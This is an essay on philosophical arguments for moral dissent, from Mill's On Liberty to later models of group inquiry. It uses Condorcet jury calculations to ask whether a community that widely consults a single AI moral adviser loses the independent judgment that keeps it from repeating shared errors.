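# The value of moral dissent: Mill, Kitcher and Zollman, and the case of one widely consulted AI adviser

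## Moral dissent and group inquiry: the ideas the arguments need

Moral dissent means holding, arguing for or living by a moral view that most of one's community rejects. The term applies whether or not the dissenter is right. Abolitionists in slaveholding societies were moral dissenters, and so were the people who went on defending slavery after their neighbors had turned against it. Some defend dissent by appealing to the dissenter's rights, and others by arguing that it benefits everyone else, because a community finds the truth more reliably when some of its members disagree. The British philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known version of this second defense in *On Liberty* (1859). Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, argued in 1990 that a scientific community does better when its members spread themselves over rival theories. Kevin Zollman showed in 2007 and 2010, with models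 of researchers linked in networks, that a group can learn less well when information flows freely among all its members.

These arguments are about people who learn from one another. Many people can now put the same moral question to one AI system. Suppose the system judges moral questions better than most of the people who consult it. Those people would each do better by following its advice than by trusting their own judgment. The puzzle is how the community could be worse off as a result.

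### Reasons to value dissent, and ways to have it

Here, an argument for free opinion is truth-tracking if its premise is that free opinion makes a community more likely to reach true beliefs, and rights-based if its premise is that people are entitled to free opinion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech*, many liberals hold that each person has a moral right to speak and listen, which puts duties on others, especially the state, while Mill's case is instrumental and based on benefits for knowledge.

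Rights-based and truth-tracking arguments can lead to different conclusions. In *Preferring Non-Testimonial Belief is a Social Virtue*, Hazlett imagines a politician who has thugs smash a newspaper's press to stop a story about a bribe. The story is false, so the voters end up with truer beliefs than they would have had, but the election is still a disgrace. A rights-based argument explains why. It gives much weaker grounds for objecting to an adviser whom people consult freely, since nobody has stopped them from hearing anything else. A truth-tracking argument can give grounds for objecting even then, but it depends on facts about how communities learn. If a community that follows a good adviser does end up with truer moral beliefs, the argument favors the adviser.

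A country can protect every opinion and still contain nobody who holds the unpopular ones. Fleisher argues in *Rational Endorsement* that inquiry needs people who commit to a minority theory and defend it against objections. He cites a dispute about small skeletons from the Indonesian island of Flores, which some paleoanthropologists assign to a new human species and others to modern humans with a growth disorder. The disagreement pushed each camp to look for new evidence and recheck old assumptions. This is a single case, but Fleisher also cites psychological experiments in which groups that start out divided reason better. He therefore thinks researchers should not simply defer to the best expert in their field, though laypeople and policymakers usually should. In ethics it is hard to say who the laypeople are, because everyone has to decide how to treat others and no profession has an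 agreed claim to decide for the rest.

A committed dissenter need not believe the minority view. Fleisher gives the example of Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly colored moth. Her colleagues think the colors warn predators that the moth is toxic, while a newer hypothesis treats them as signals between moths. Ellie thinks the warning theory is more probable, but since hardly anyone is working on the newer one, she takes it up, publishes in its favor and defends it for years. It would be irrational for her to believe a theory she thinks is more likely false than true. She can still reasonably pursue it, because pursuing a theory means working on it or trying it out, and whether that is reasonable depends on what the whole field needs to learn. The philosopher Larry Laudan drew a similar line between accepting a theory and pursuing it. As Fischer reports in *The Pursuitworthiness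 of Experiments*, Laudan thought scientists often pursue theories that are plainly less worthy of belief than their rivals.

So even if an adviser is right that some moral view is probably false, and its users are right to agree, the community might still need a few people to try the view out. Fleisher sets two limits. Nobody should take up a theory already known to be false, and moral reasons override the interests of inquiry. The second limit matters more in ethics than in entomology, because a person who tries out a mistaken moral view may harm others, whereas Ellie's hypothesis harms no one if it is wrong.

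### One good judge against many fair ones

The puzzle about the adviser depends on the difference between a reliable person and a reliable group. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks give that name to the claim that rational individuals can form irrational groups and irrational individuals can form rational ones. They show that some versions of the claim are true and others false, depending on the standards applied to the individual and the group. If a version holds, we cannot infer a good rule for a community from a good rule for one of its members.

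Hazlett imagines some hostages, all fairly good at arithmetic, who must give their captor the right answer to a hard problem. They could each work it out alone and compare results, repeating the exercise until they agree, or they could draw straws and let one person answer for all. Working separately is clearly safer. Suppose they agree to do that, but one of them, Elinor, copies her neighbor so that she can watch lectures on her tablet. Her own answer may be no worse than it would have been, but the group has lost a check on its result.

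A calculation gives the size of the effect. Let 101 people vote on a moral question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent, so that one person's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The chance that at least 51 of them are right is

$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}(0.6)^k(0.4)^{101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

On average about 61 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about 5, so the number seldom falls below 51. This is an instance of the theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* states that if voters are independent and all have the same chance, above one half, of being right, then the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty.

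Now suppose all 101 people copy one judge who is right 90 percent of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 percent to 90, but the accuracy of the group's verdict falls from 98 percent to 90. Whenever the judge is wrong, all 101 people are wrong and nobody objects.

Only the vote is right 98 percent of the time, though. People who each act on their own judgment are still wrong 40 percent of the time, and communities never vote on most moral choices, such as whether to eat meat or what to tell a dying parent. Unless people pool their judgments and act on the result, they will be right more often if they follow the good judge (90 percent) than if they follow their own judgment (60 percent). Law, custom and public argument pool judgments to some extent, but presumably none of them does it as well as a count of independent votes.

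Under the theorem, dissent also has no value in itself. On a typical question, about forty people in the independent group disagree with the majority, and they are nearly always wrong. They help only because they have copied no one. Mill, Kitcher and Zollman go further and claim that what dissenters say or try changes what the others learn.

Most real deference lies between no copying and total copying. Jury theorists have a model for it, which Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, sets out. Each voter follows an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability and otherwise votes on their own judgment. With 101 voters who are right 60 percent of the time and a leader who is right 90 percent of the time, the model gives these results:

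| Chance that a voter follows the leader | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.9% |
| 5% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 97.7% |
| 17% (one in six) | 95.0% |
| 30% | 90.5% |
| 100% | 90.0% |

A little deference to a better judge helps the group, but heavy deference hurts it. Most of the damage has occurred by the time voters follow the leader three times in ten, when the vote is scarcely better than the leader alone. When the leader errs, a voter is right only by ignoring the leader and then judging correctly, and the chance of this drops below one half once the chance of following passes one in six. Beyond that point, adding voters makes the majority more likely to repeat the leader's mistake. Karge gives the general limit as $\Delta p/(1+\Delta p)$, where $\Delta p$ is the margin by which voters favor the right answer over a wrong one when they judge for themselves (here 0.2).

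### Errors that a whole community shares

Real people's moral errors are not independent, which reduces the crowd's advantage considerably. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call the independence premise "notoriously violated." A secret ballot keeps voters from copying one another, but it doesn't remove the influences they share. People who grow up in the same society hear the same stories and use the same moral vocabulary, and when these mislead one person, they tend to mislead others too.

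Suppose that a community's common culture points toward the truth on three quarters of moral questions, and each member is right 70 percent of the time on those. On the remaining quarter it points away from the truth, and each member is right 30 percent of the time. The average is still 60 percent. But a majority of 101 is now right on almost all of the first group of questions and wrong on almost all of the second, so it is right about 75 percent of the time overall. Adding another million voters from the same culture would not help. Dietrich and Spiekermann prove that, under defensible premises, large groups do better than small ones but remain fallible. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "the group cannot beat the facts," where the facts include all the evidence and influences its members share.

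In this example the single judge, who is right 90 percent of the time, is more accurate than the crowd even when the crowd votes. Anyone who thinks that moral errors usually run through whole societies should therefore find a reliable adviser more attractive than they would from Condorcet's numbers alone. The pseudonymous writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues this way in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. Nearly every past society practiced oppressive discrimination, fought needless wars or tortured prisoners, so it would be strange if the present one were the first to avoid grave error. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, provided the systems are well tested, philosophically able and willing to revise their values.

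The historical premise is hard to dispute, but it leaves open whether an AI system that learned from a society's writings would be free of that society's mistakes. It also supports listening to dissenters about as well as it supports consulting an adviser. A community with shared errors needs judgment that was not shaped by the same influences. A good adviser might provide it, and so might the few members who have come to think differently.

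### What could make a moral answer correct

All these percentages make sense only if moral questions have better and worse answers. Philosophers disagree about what that could mean, but the truth-tracking arguments can start from several of their positions.

Moral realists believe that there are moral facts, which hold whatever anyone thinks of them. These facts provide the correct answers that Condorcet's theorem requires, but the realist must also assume that people judge moral questions more accurately than a coin toss would. We can check a weather forecaster's predictions against the weather, but we have no agreed set of correct moral answers to check the adviser against, so its 90 percent accuracy is an assumption of the puzzle that no one has measured.

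A constructivist holds that people in some sense make moral truths, for instance through the principles they would agree on under fair conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, jury theorems can apply to such truths if the construction comes before the decision, so that the vote does not create its own standard of correctness. An influential adviser can make that condition harder to meet. If moral truth were whatever a community came to accept, an adviser whom everyone followed could never be wrong. The constructivist therefore needs a standard that the adviser's influence does not change, such as what people would accept after free and informed discussion.

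Others speak only of moral progress, not of moral truth. On their view, the end of slavery made things better, whether or not it brought anyone nearer to a fact. Condorcet's theorem fits this position awkwardly, but other models suit it well. In the one that Mayo-Wilson and colleagues use, members of a group repeatedly choose among several actions, seeing after each round how their own and their neighbors' choices turned out. The model assigns each outcome a number, higher for better, and the best action is the one with the highest average, so the model needs no true theory. Speaking only of progress still requires that people can recognize a better outcome by some measure other than their current approval, since otherwise every change of opinion would count as an improvement.

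None of these arguments should persuade someone who thinks moral judgments only express tastes and can't be right or wrong. That person might still want an adviser for another purpose. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that, if there are no moral facts, AI systems should act on a compromise among the views people would hold after ideal reflection, weighted by how many would hold each.

### The single adviser

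A single adviser is one AI system that a large share of a community consults on moral questions. In the idealized case, many people use the system, it gives uniform advice (the same recommendation to everyone who asks the same question), and its users follow that advice. How closely actual AI systems fit this idealization is an empirical question, and most of the evidence dates from 2023 onward.

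Each part contributes to the problem. If few people consulted the adviser, it would make few mistakes. If it had many users but drew a separate answer for each, with a 90 percent chance of being right and independent errors, a majority of 101 users would almost never be wrong. And if people followed it one time in twenty, the community would do slightly better than one that never asked, as the table above shows.

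People can also follow advice in different ways. Hazlett compares a person who asks a biologist whether whales descend from land mammals, and believes the answer, with one who asks to see some of the anatomical evidence. The second person relies less on the biologist's word. Hazlett also accepts the philosopher David Estlund's point that voters may defer to someone who has no vote, as long as they do not defer blindly and the advice they take is right more often than the adviser's advice in general. Users of an AI adviser who could tell its good answers from its bad ones would meet that condition. Asking for reasons is a weaker safeguard, however, if everyone gets the same reasons from the same source, because a persuasive bad argument can lead them all into the same error.

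Consulting several AI systems would not necessarily restore independence either. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared a panel of nine AI judges with a simulated panel whose members had the same individual error patterns but erred independently on items of equal difficulty. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges were worth only about two independent votes. The items were language-classification problems, not moral ones, but *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise reports that language models often err on the same cases. A user has little chance of noticing these shared errors. In *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) calculate that among twenty independent advisers, each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost never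 wrong, yet at least two advisers take each side about 61 percent of the time. Disagreement is therefore normal even in an excellent panel, while unanimity looks the same to the user whether all the advisers are right or all are wrong.

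## 1859: Mill's case for hearing dissent, and the objections to it

In the second chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argues that dissent benefits the people who hear it, because those whose opinions are disputed come to hold truer ones and understand the true ones better. He opposes governments that suppress opinions and, even more, a public that wants them suppressed. He holds that if all of humanity but one person agreed, they would have no more right to silence that person than he would have, if he had the power, to silence them.

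Mill says the "peculiar evil" of silencing an opinion is that it robs everyone else, including people not yet born, and he gives little weight to the dissenter's own loss. If the opinion is true, they lose the chance to give up an error, and if it is false, they lose the clearer grasp of the truth that comes from seeing the truth attacked. Mill later adds a third possibility, which he thinks is the most common, that the accepted opinion and the rejected one each contain part of the truth.

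The freedom Mill wants covers "any doctrine, however immoral it may be considered," and his example is the doctrine that a private citizen may kill a tyrant. He would let the state punish someone for urging a particular killing, but only if an overt act follows and the urging was probably connected to it. In *The "Open Society" and its Fallacies* (1960), the American political theorist Willmoore Kendall, one of Mill's harshest critics, argued that even this exception was a mistake, because it would let a legislature silence people who recommend some conduct simply by declaring that conduct a crime.

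### Certainty and infallibility

Mill first considers the case where the silenced opinion is true. The people silencing it may sincerely deny this, but Mill replies that they are not infallible, and that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility." Hardly anyone claims to be infallible in general, but people seldom doubt a particular opinion they feel sure of. They usually feel sure because those around them agree, which is a poor guide because it depends on where they live. The causes that made a man an Anglican in London would have made him a Buddhist or a Confucian in Peking. The agreement of a whole age is no safer a guide, since people in every age have held opinions that later generations found absurd.

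If people go wrong so easily, it is puzzling that so many of their opinions are reasonable. Mill's explanation is that they can correct their mistakes through experience and discussion. They need both, because someone has to point out what the facts mean. It follows that a person's judgment deserves trust only while the means of correcting it are at hand. Even the Catholic Church, he notes, listens to a devil's advocate before it declares someone a saint. He adds that people could not be so sure of Newton's physics if the law forbade them to question it. (Physicists did later find that it fails at very high speeds and in strong gravity, which rather helps his case.)

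Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on fallible judgments, so they may also ban a doctrine they have good reason to think false and harmful. They have levied bad taxes and fought unjust wars, yet nobody concludes that they should levy no taxes and fight no wars. Mill answers that we may presume an opinion true because it has survived every attempt to refute it, but not in order to prevent such attempts. He argues that we are justified in acting on an opinion only if people are free to contradict it.

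A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose that a belief has an 80 percent chance of being true. If it is false, free critics will expose it three times in four, and if it is true, they will never bring it down. Once they have tried and failed, the chance that the belief is true is

$$\frac{0.8}{0.8+0.2\times 0.25}\approx 0.94.$$

More generally, if $p$ is the chance that the belief is true before anyone attacks it and $d$ is the chance that critics expose it if it is false, then the chance that it is true once it has survived is $p/(p+(1-p)(1-d))$. A censor who silences the critics sets $d$ to zero. The belief then survives whether or not it is true, so its chance of being true stays at 80 percent however long it lasts.

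### Silencing an opinion without calling it false

James Fitzjames Stephen, an English lawyer who later became a judge, attacked Mill in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873). He objected that people can silence an opinion without claiming to be infallible, or even claiming that the opinion is false. They may think it true but dangerous, or have no view of its truth and expect discussion of it to do harm. For example, a government that bans publishing a recipe for nerve gas does not doubt that the recipe works. According to Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty*, Stephen valued liberty only as a means to the well-being of society, and thought we should weigh the advantages and disadvantages of each liberty in its circumstances. Mill also claims to argue from liberty's benefits, so Stephen was judging liberty by a standard that Mill claimed to accept.

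Mill had answered part of this in advance. He says that an opinion's usefulness is as open to dispute as its truth, so censors who appeal to usefulness are still claiming infallibility, but about a different question. He adds that people cannot fairly discuss whether a doctrine is useful if they may not discuss whether it is true, because those who think it harmful will often give its falsehood as their main reason. This is a good answer to someone who wants to ban atheism for the sake of public order. It does not work for the nerve gas recipe, because nobody disputes the recipe's truth or its harm, but Mill's chapter is about doctrines, and a recipe is hardly a doctrine.

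In *On Compromise* (1874), John Morley, a younger admirer of Mill's, held that a belief in one's own infallibility need not lead to intolerance. A person might be certain of a doctrine and still think that persuasion was the only decent way to spread it.

Mill's definition is compatible with Morley's point. Mill defines assuming infallibility as deciding a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, not as feeling sure. But on this definition, saying that censors assume infallibility only means that they censor, which gives no separate reason to think they are wrong. That reason has to come from Mill's premise about correction. A community that silences its critics loses its best means of discovering its mistakes, including any mistake it made in silencing them.

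A bad tax is different, because everyone remains free to complain about it. The contrast is imperfect, though, because a law against a way of living also prevents people from gathering evidence about how it would turn out. Mill accepted this consequence and defended "experiments of living" in his next chapter.

An argument from benefits cannot easily support a rule without exceptions. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, himself a utilitarian, thought Stephen's book full of willful paradox but agreed with him on this point. In his *Review of Fitzjames Stephen, Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* (1873), Sidgwick wrote that Mill had looked for absolute practical maxims in *On Liberty* and forgotten that the utilitarian method cannot supply them. A doctrine could be so harmful, and so unlikely to be true, that a community would gain by suppressing it. The best reply open to Mill is that someone would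 have to identify these exceptions, and censors have generally believed they had found one.

### Persecutors who meant well

Mill tests his argument on religion and morals, where he expects it to look weakest. An Athenian court condemned Socrates to death for impiety and for corrupting the young, and Mill sees every reason to think the judges honestly believed him guilty. He thinks those who condemned Jesus as a blasphemer were no worse than people usually are, and perhaps better. The high priest who tore his clothes in horror was probably as sincere as the respectable churchgoers of 1859, most of whom would have done the same in his place. Mill also notes that Saint Paul was one of those who persecuted the first Christians.

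Marcus Aurelius is the most telling case because he comes closest to the reliable single judge of the earlier examples. Mill describes him as the most enlightened man of his time, just, tender-hearted and open-minded, with unlimited power. But he persecuted the Christians, though historians disagree about how much of the persecution he ordered himself. As Mill tells it, the emperor saw that Roman society was in a bad state and believed that reverence for the old gods held it together. He did not believe Christian doctrines, and he saw a new religion that aimed to dissolve this bond as a public danger. Mill concludes that anyone who wants to punish a doctrine should first ask whether they are wiser and better than Marcus Aurelius.

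Mill chose these examples because he and his readers agreed that the dissenter had been right. For each of them there must have been many silenced dissenters whom nobody misses, so we cannot infer from these cases how often a suppressed moral opinion is true. The cases do show that the usual signs of sound judgment are unreliable. The persecutors were wrong even though they were sincere and respectable, most of their neighbors agreed with them, and one was also learned and humane. Suppressing one badly needed moral reform might also harm a society more than tolerating a hundred foolish sects.

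### Whether truth wins on its own

Samuel Johnson had defended persecution as an ordeal that truth ought to pass through and always survives. Mill calls this a "pleasant falsehood". He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and each time the authorities put it down. They crushed the Lollards in England and the Hussites in Bohemia, and later rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy and Flanders. In Mill's view, Christianity survived in Rome only because the persecutions were brief and far apart. He thinks truth's one real advantage is that people can keep rediscovering it until it appears at a time when nobody manages to suppress it.

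That is less comforting in ethics than in astronomy, where delaying a discovery for two centuries does not affect the planets. If persecution delays the recognition that slavery is wrong, several more generations live and die as slaves.

But if persecution can suppress truth so easily, it is hard to see why truth should do well in free discussion. Mill himself says that people are no more zealous for truth than they often are for error. Later writers answered by comparing discussion to a market, which Mill had not done. In 1919 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that the best test of a thought's truth is its power to win acceptance in the competition of the market, and lawyers have spoken of a "marketplace of ideas" ever since.

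Economics gives this comparison little support. Competition leads producers to supply what people are willing to pay for, and people may pay for stories that flatter or amuse them. Even those who want the truth often cannot recognize it, because they lack the information they are looking for. Finding things out also costs much more than repeating them, so in a market investigators tend to earn less than their work is worth to everyone else. A free market gives car buyers a reasonable chance of getting the cars they want, but it would take a separate argument to show that a free market in opinions gives people true ones.

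One can accept these objections and still ask who would do better. *The Marketplace of Ideas* (2023), a post on the law-and-economics blog Truth on the Market, grants that false ideas often seem to win but predicts that government control of speech would fail much more badly. This may well be enough to defend free speech, but it doesn't show that a community with free speech will find the truth. It also leaves out arrangements that are neither censorship nor a free-for-all, such as courts, which hear both sides under rules of evidence, and scientific journals, which ask for data.

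Mill needs only the weaker claim that a community has little chance of correcting its errors *without* free discussion. Even so, he has to assume that discussion brings down false beliefs more readily than true ones. The calculation above assumed that critics never defeat a true belief. Let $e$ be the chance that they do. If the community adopts whichever side wins the argument, the contest makes it more likely to be right only when

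$$(1-p)\,d > p\,e.$$

With $d$ at 75 percent, an open contest does more good than harm only if $e$ is below about 19 percent for the belief with an 80 percent chance of being true, and below 0.8 percent for a belief with a 99 percent chance. So when a belief is better established, a smaller amount of misleading argument is enough for an open contest to do more harm than good.

Mill would probably make two replies. First, a belief deserves 99 percent confidence only because it has already survived many challenges, so that figure can't show that the challenges were unnecessary. Second, a community that keeps discussion open can return to a truth it has wrongly abandoned, while a censor's mistake may last as long as the censorship. How reassuring the second reply is depends on how long the return takes and who suffers in the meantime.

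### Dissent that harms inquiry

Some dissent seems to make a community worse at finding the truth. The philosophers of science Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that this had happened in climate research. Scientists had to spend their time answering many unhelpful objections and demands, and some were personally attacked. As a result, they grew wary of certain topics or stated their conclusions more timidly than the evidence warranted.

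Biddle and Leuschner proposed a test for such cases. Dissent from a hypothesis is likely to be harmful when four conditions hold: wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would have severe consequences, the dissenting research breaks established standards, the research protects producers from risk at the expense of the public, and the producers and the public are largely different people. Badly designed studies that a chemical company pays for to show that its product is safe would meet all four conditions. If the studies mislead regulators, the company keeps its profits and other people fall ill.

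Mill's own premises count against much of this conduct. Threatening a researcher is an attempt to silence someone, whatever the politics of the person making the threat. Mill also thought it a grave offense to argue sophistically, suppress facts or misrepresent the opposing view. But he saw no way for the law to punish this, because people who are neither ignorant nor incompetent continually do it in good faith. So finding that some dissent does harm doesn't settle what anyone should do about it. Journals can reject bad studies and universities can protect their staff without banning any opinion.

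The test is difficult to apply to moral dissent, although wrongly rejecting a moral belief can have severe consequences, often for other people. Someone who argues that a minority should lose its civil rights risks little personally, but members of the minority may have to spend years defending their standing, and some will give up and leave the discussion. The problem is the condition about established standards, because moral philosophers have no agreement about method comparable to climate scientists' broad agreement on how to calibrate a thermometer. If a community used its prevailing moral opinions as the standard instead, every moral dissenter would fail it, including the abolitionists.

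Ava Thomas Wright (2021) defends, on Mill's grounds, the freedom to dispute even a belief that is beyond serious doubt, such as the roundness of the Earth. Most people have never checked the evidence and would not know how to assess much of it. They can reasonably trust the scientists partly because anyone who could refute the scientists is free to do so. On this view, the benefit comes from the freedom to object, even though flat-earthers contribute nothing to geography. The defense does not require anyone to listen to them for long.

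### When each side has part of the truth

Mill thinks that in most disputes each side is partly right. Popular opinions on morals and politics are often true but incomplete, and unpopular opinions tend to contain the missing part. He gives the example of Rousseau, who attacked modern civilization in the eighteenth century, when nearly every educated person admired it. Mill thinks Rousseau's opponents were nearer the truth, but they had overlooked the worth of a simple life and the damage that an artificial society can do to people's characters, and Rousseau made them notice.

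He says the same of politics, where a party of order and a party of reform each keep the other within reason, and then of Christian morality. The New Testament, he argues, was never a complete moral system, because it assumed an older code and corrected only parts of it. The morality the churches later built on it emphasizes obedience and the avoidance of evil. The modern idea of duty to the public comes mainly from the Greeks and Romans. A society that learned its morals only from its own accepted teachers would therefore have missed something important, even if everything they taught was true.

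Mill expects the champions of neglected truths to be one-sided, and his argument doesn't require them to be fair-minded. He admits that free discussion often makes partisans more extreme, but he thinks calmer bystanders benefit because they hear both sides and can combine the part of the truth that each holds. This is an empirical claim, and it depends on enough bystanders listening to both.

A more serious objection is that Mill makes it sound as though every dissenter has something to teach. Even when the world is right, he says, "it is always probable" that dissenters have something worth hearing. Applied carelessly, this would lead people to look for the truth midway between abolitionists and slaveholders. But even a thoroughly bad argument can contain a neglected truth. Some defenders of American slavery pointed out, correctly, that free factory workers were miserable, and a listener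 could learn from this without coming any closer to their conclusion. Mill's advice, then, is to look for the fact or interest that the majority has ignored, not to adopt a position halfway between the two sides.

### Whether a society needs an orthodoxy

Kendall saw the chapter as a threat to the existence of any settled society. He argues that if Mill is right, a society can have no public truth. It must treat every question as open, in its schools as well as its parliament, and give a heresy the same public standing as the faith that all its members privately share. Its members' freedom then takes away the society's freedom to uphold what it believes. The magazine Chronicles quotes Kendall as writing elsewhere that "by no means are all questions open questions," because some are so basic that a society would destroy itself by opening them. He thought that Americans should treat the legitimacy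 of communism as a closed question. He also predicted that complete openness would lead to ever deeper disagreement, until politics broke down.

Kendall traces all this to skepticism. He reads Mill as denying that anyone can know which side of a dispute is right, and as having no other basis for demanding free speech. The text does not support this reading, because Mill makes two claims that a skeptic could not. He says that people may and must act on the opinions that have survived criticism, and that human well-being can almost be measured by the number and importance of the truths that nobody disputes any longer. Mill also does not ask a society to give up its convictions. It can hold a belief, act on it and write it into law while allowing people to say that the belief is false. Most countries, for example, punish theft but let anyone publish a book against private property.

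The prediction of breakdown is harder to dismiss, because it concerns what people will do, and Mill agrees that free discussion can sharpen sectarian feeling. Any society needs some agreement to function. But Kendall's argument would protect a bad orthodoxy as firmly as a good one. He thought that if the consensus in the Southern states favored racial segregation, those states should be free to impose it, and that civil rights campaigners were disrupting that consensus. They were, but anyone who thinks they were right to disrupt it cannot accept that a society's moral consensus deserves protection simply because the society rests on it.

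### Neighbors and employers as censors

By 1859 English courts seldom punished anyone for an opinion, though it still happened. In 1857 a Cornish court sentenced Thomas Pooley to twenty-one months in prison for speaking offensive words about Christianity and writing them on a gate. He received a pardon that December. Mill thought the real danger was that people kept quiet for fear of what others would think of them and, if they had no private means, of losing their work. He writes that men "might as well be imprisoned" as shut out from earning their bread.

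This kind of pressure leads people to hide their opinions rather than give them up, so heresies persist for generations among small groups of thinkers and nobody examines them properly. The false ones survive because no one has refuted them in public. Mill thinks the worst harm falls on people who are not heretics, because many able but timid people never follow a train of thought to its end for fear of reaching a conclusion that others would call irreligious or immoral.

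Stephen answered that morality is largely social pressure. As Liberty Fund explains his view, the custom of regarding certain conduct with aversion is "the essence of morality," and fear of the neighbors prevents far more acts than fear of the law does. If that is right, nobody can object to social pressure as such without objecting to morality.

But Stephen is talking mainly about conduct, while Mill's chapter is about opinions. People can shun a man for beating his horse and still give a hearing to someone who argues that animals feel no pain. Mill also did not ask anyone to approve of everything they hear. He wanted public opinion to condemn dishonesty, malice and bigotry in argument, whichever side they appeared on, but not to infer these vices from the side a person takes. He considered it the worst offense to brand opponents as bad and immoral people.

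This last rule is much easier to follow in astronomy than in ethics. When two people disagree about whether it is wrong to eat meat, one of them thinks the other takes part in something wrong every day, which naturally affects her opinion of him. A person who hears someone argue that people of his race count for less may reasonably take it as an injury and not merely as a proposition to consider. Moral dissenters will therefore suffer more socially than scientific ones, even in a tolerant society, and a community can run short of them without anyone trying to silence them.

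### Dead dogma

In the second half of the argument, Mill supposes that the censor is right and the accepted opinion is true. He argues that people who never hear it challenged will hold it "as a dead dogma, not a living truth." They will forget why it is true and eventually what it means.

Mill thinks people need to hear errors to know the grounds of a truth, except in subjects like geometry, where all the argument is on one side. Students can learn geometry without meeting people who deny the theorems. Elsewhere the truth depends on a balance between conflicting reasons. In science, some other theory might always explain the same facts. In morals, religion and politics, he reckons, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists in dealing with the considerations that seem to favor its rivals. A person who does not know these considerations cannot know whether they have an answer,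 which is the point of Mill's best-known remark on the subject: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that."

Mill wants people to hear opposing arguments "from persons who actually believe them" and so will do their utmost to defend them. He thinks it isn't enough to hear them from one's own teachers, who will present them along with the refutations. A teacher who thinks an argument is bad will probably present a weak version of it, perhaps without noticing.

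Most people have neither the time nor the training for this, and Mill considers the suggestion that they leave it to specialists and trust that somebody can answer every objection. He replies that the specialists still have to meet the objections in their strongest form, and that they will not if the law or public opinion prevents anyone from raising them. This succeeds as a reply to a censor, but it concedes a lot, since the objections need only reach the experts and everyone else can go on believing as they did. Mill then appeals to the Protestant principle that each person is responsible for their own religion and cannot pass that responsibility on to a teacher. Many people feel the same about their moral choices, but Mill offers no further argument to someone who doesn't.

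The loss of meaning is the more serious charge, and Mill's evidence for it is Victorian Christianity. Christians say they believe that the poor are blessed, that they should not judge others, and that someone whose cloak is taken should give up his coat as well. Mill thinks hardly one in a thousand guides his conduct by these sayings. Most respect the words but do what their class and country expect. He argues that teachers and learners both "go to sleep at their post" when no enemy is left in the field. Christian beliefs meant more to the early Christians, and the beliefs particular to small sects still mean more to their members, who often have to defend them.

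The observation seems true, but it has another explanation. The first members of a movement chose it, often sacrificing a great deal, while most later members were born into it. Converts would probably take a doctrine more seriously than people who inherited it, even if the amount of controversy never changed. Mill mentions this difference but does not separate its effect from that of controversy. A similar explanation applies to small sects, whose half-hearted members leave for the comfortable majority.

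Other things besides controversy can also keep a belief alive. Mill concedes that people grasp the full meaning of some truths only through personal experience, usually painful. A nurse may understand vividly what it means to respect the dying without ever having met anyone who argued against it. Nearly everyone today believes that slavery is wrong, yet the belief does not seem to have lost its meaning. Many people would find it harder, though, to give the grounds for that belief and answer the arguments that slaveholders actually used. Mill's charge that people forget the grounds of unchallenged beliefs therefore looks more secure than his charge that they lose the meaning.

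Both charges may seem out of place in a truth-tracking argument, since by hypothesis the community already has the truth. *Mill and Freedom of Expression*, an encyclopedia article, suggests that the chapter can be read as resting on an ideal of character, the inquisitive and open-minded person. This ideal would justify toleration without appeal to its consequences. Some of Mill's phrases fit that reading, such as his remark that "a rational being" should not hold a truth as a prejudice.

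But two of his points do concern truth. He warns that beliefs without grounds give way "before the slightest semblance of an argument," so a community that holds the truth as dead dogma may soon lose it. And if the words of a doctrine survive while their meaning shrinks, people end up believing something different from what its founders believed, and quite possibly something false, without noticing the change because they still use the same words.

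### Freedom to dissent and a supply of dissenters

Nearly every argument so far has involved a censor, or at least a hostile public. Some of these arguments no longer apply without one. A community that allows every opinion and happens to agree does not assume infallibility in Mill's sense, because no one has decided anything for anyone else.

Other parts of the case are unaffected. In his closing summary Mill writes that people will hold even a wholly true opinion as a prejudice unless it "is suffered to be, and actually is, vigorously and earnestly contested." With the words "and actually is," Mill asks for much more than toleration. A believer who never hears an objection will not know how to answer it, whether the objectors are in prison or do not exist. The argument about half-truths is also unaffected, because a truth stays neglected if nobody asserts it, whatever the reason.

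The infallibility argument carries over in part. The belief in the earlier example has an 80 percent chance of being true, and critics would expose it three times in four if it were false. If everyone is free to test it but there is only one chance in ten that anybody seriously does, its survival raises its chance of being true to just 81 percent, whereas surviving a real test would raise it to 94. People who know that dissent is legal, but don't know that nobody has tested the belief, may well think it has passed the test.

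Mill does not fully address this. He says that our best-founded beliefs have no safeguard except "a standing invitation to the whole world" to disprove them, and that if nobody accepts the invitation, we are still far from certainty but have done the best we can. The calculation suggests that an invitation nobody accepts is worth very little, so a community could do better by finding someone to accept it.

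Mill comes close to saying so elsewhere in the chapter. He firmly denies that some people must persist in error so that others can understand the truth. He expects more and more questions to pass out of dispute as humanity improves, and he calls this inevitable and "indispensable," though he thinks it is as dangerous when the opinions are false as it is good when they are true. Even agreement on a truth has a disadvantage, because people no longer have to explain it to opponents or defend it against them. Mill thinks this loss is smaller than the benefit of agreeing, but "no trifling drawback," and he would like teachers to find a substitute for the lost controversy.

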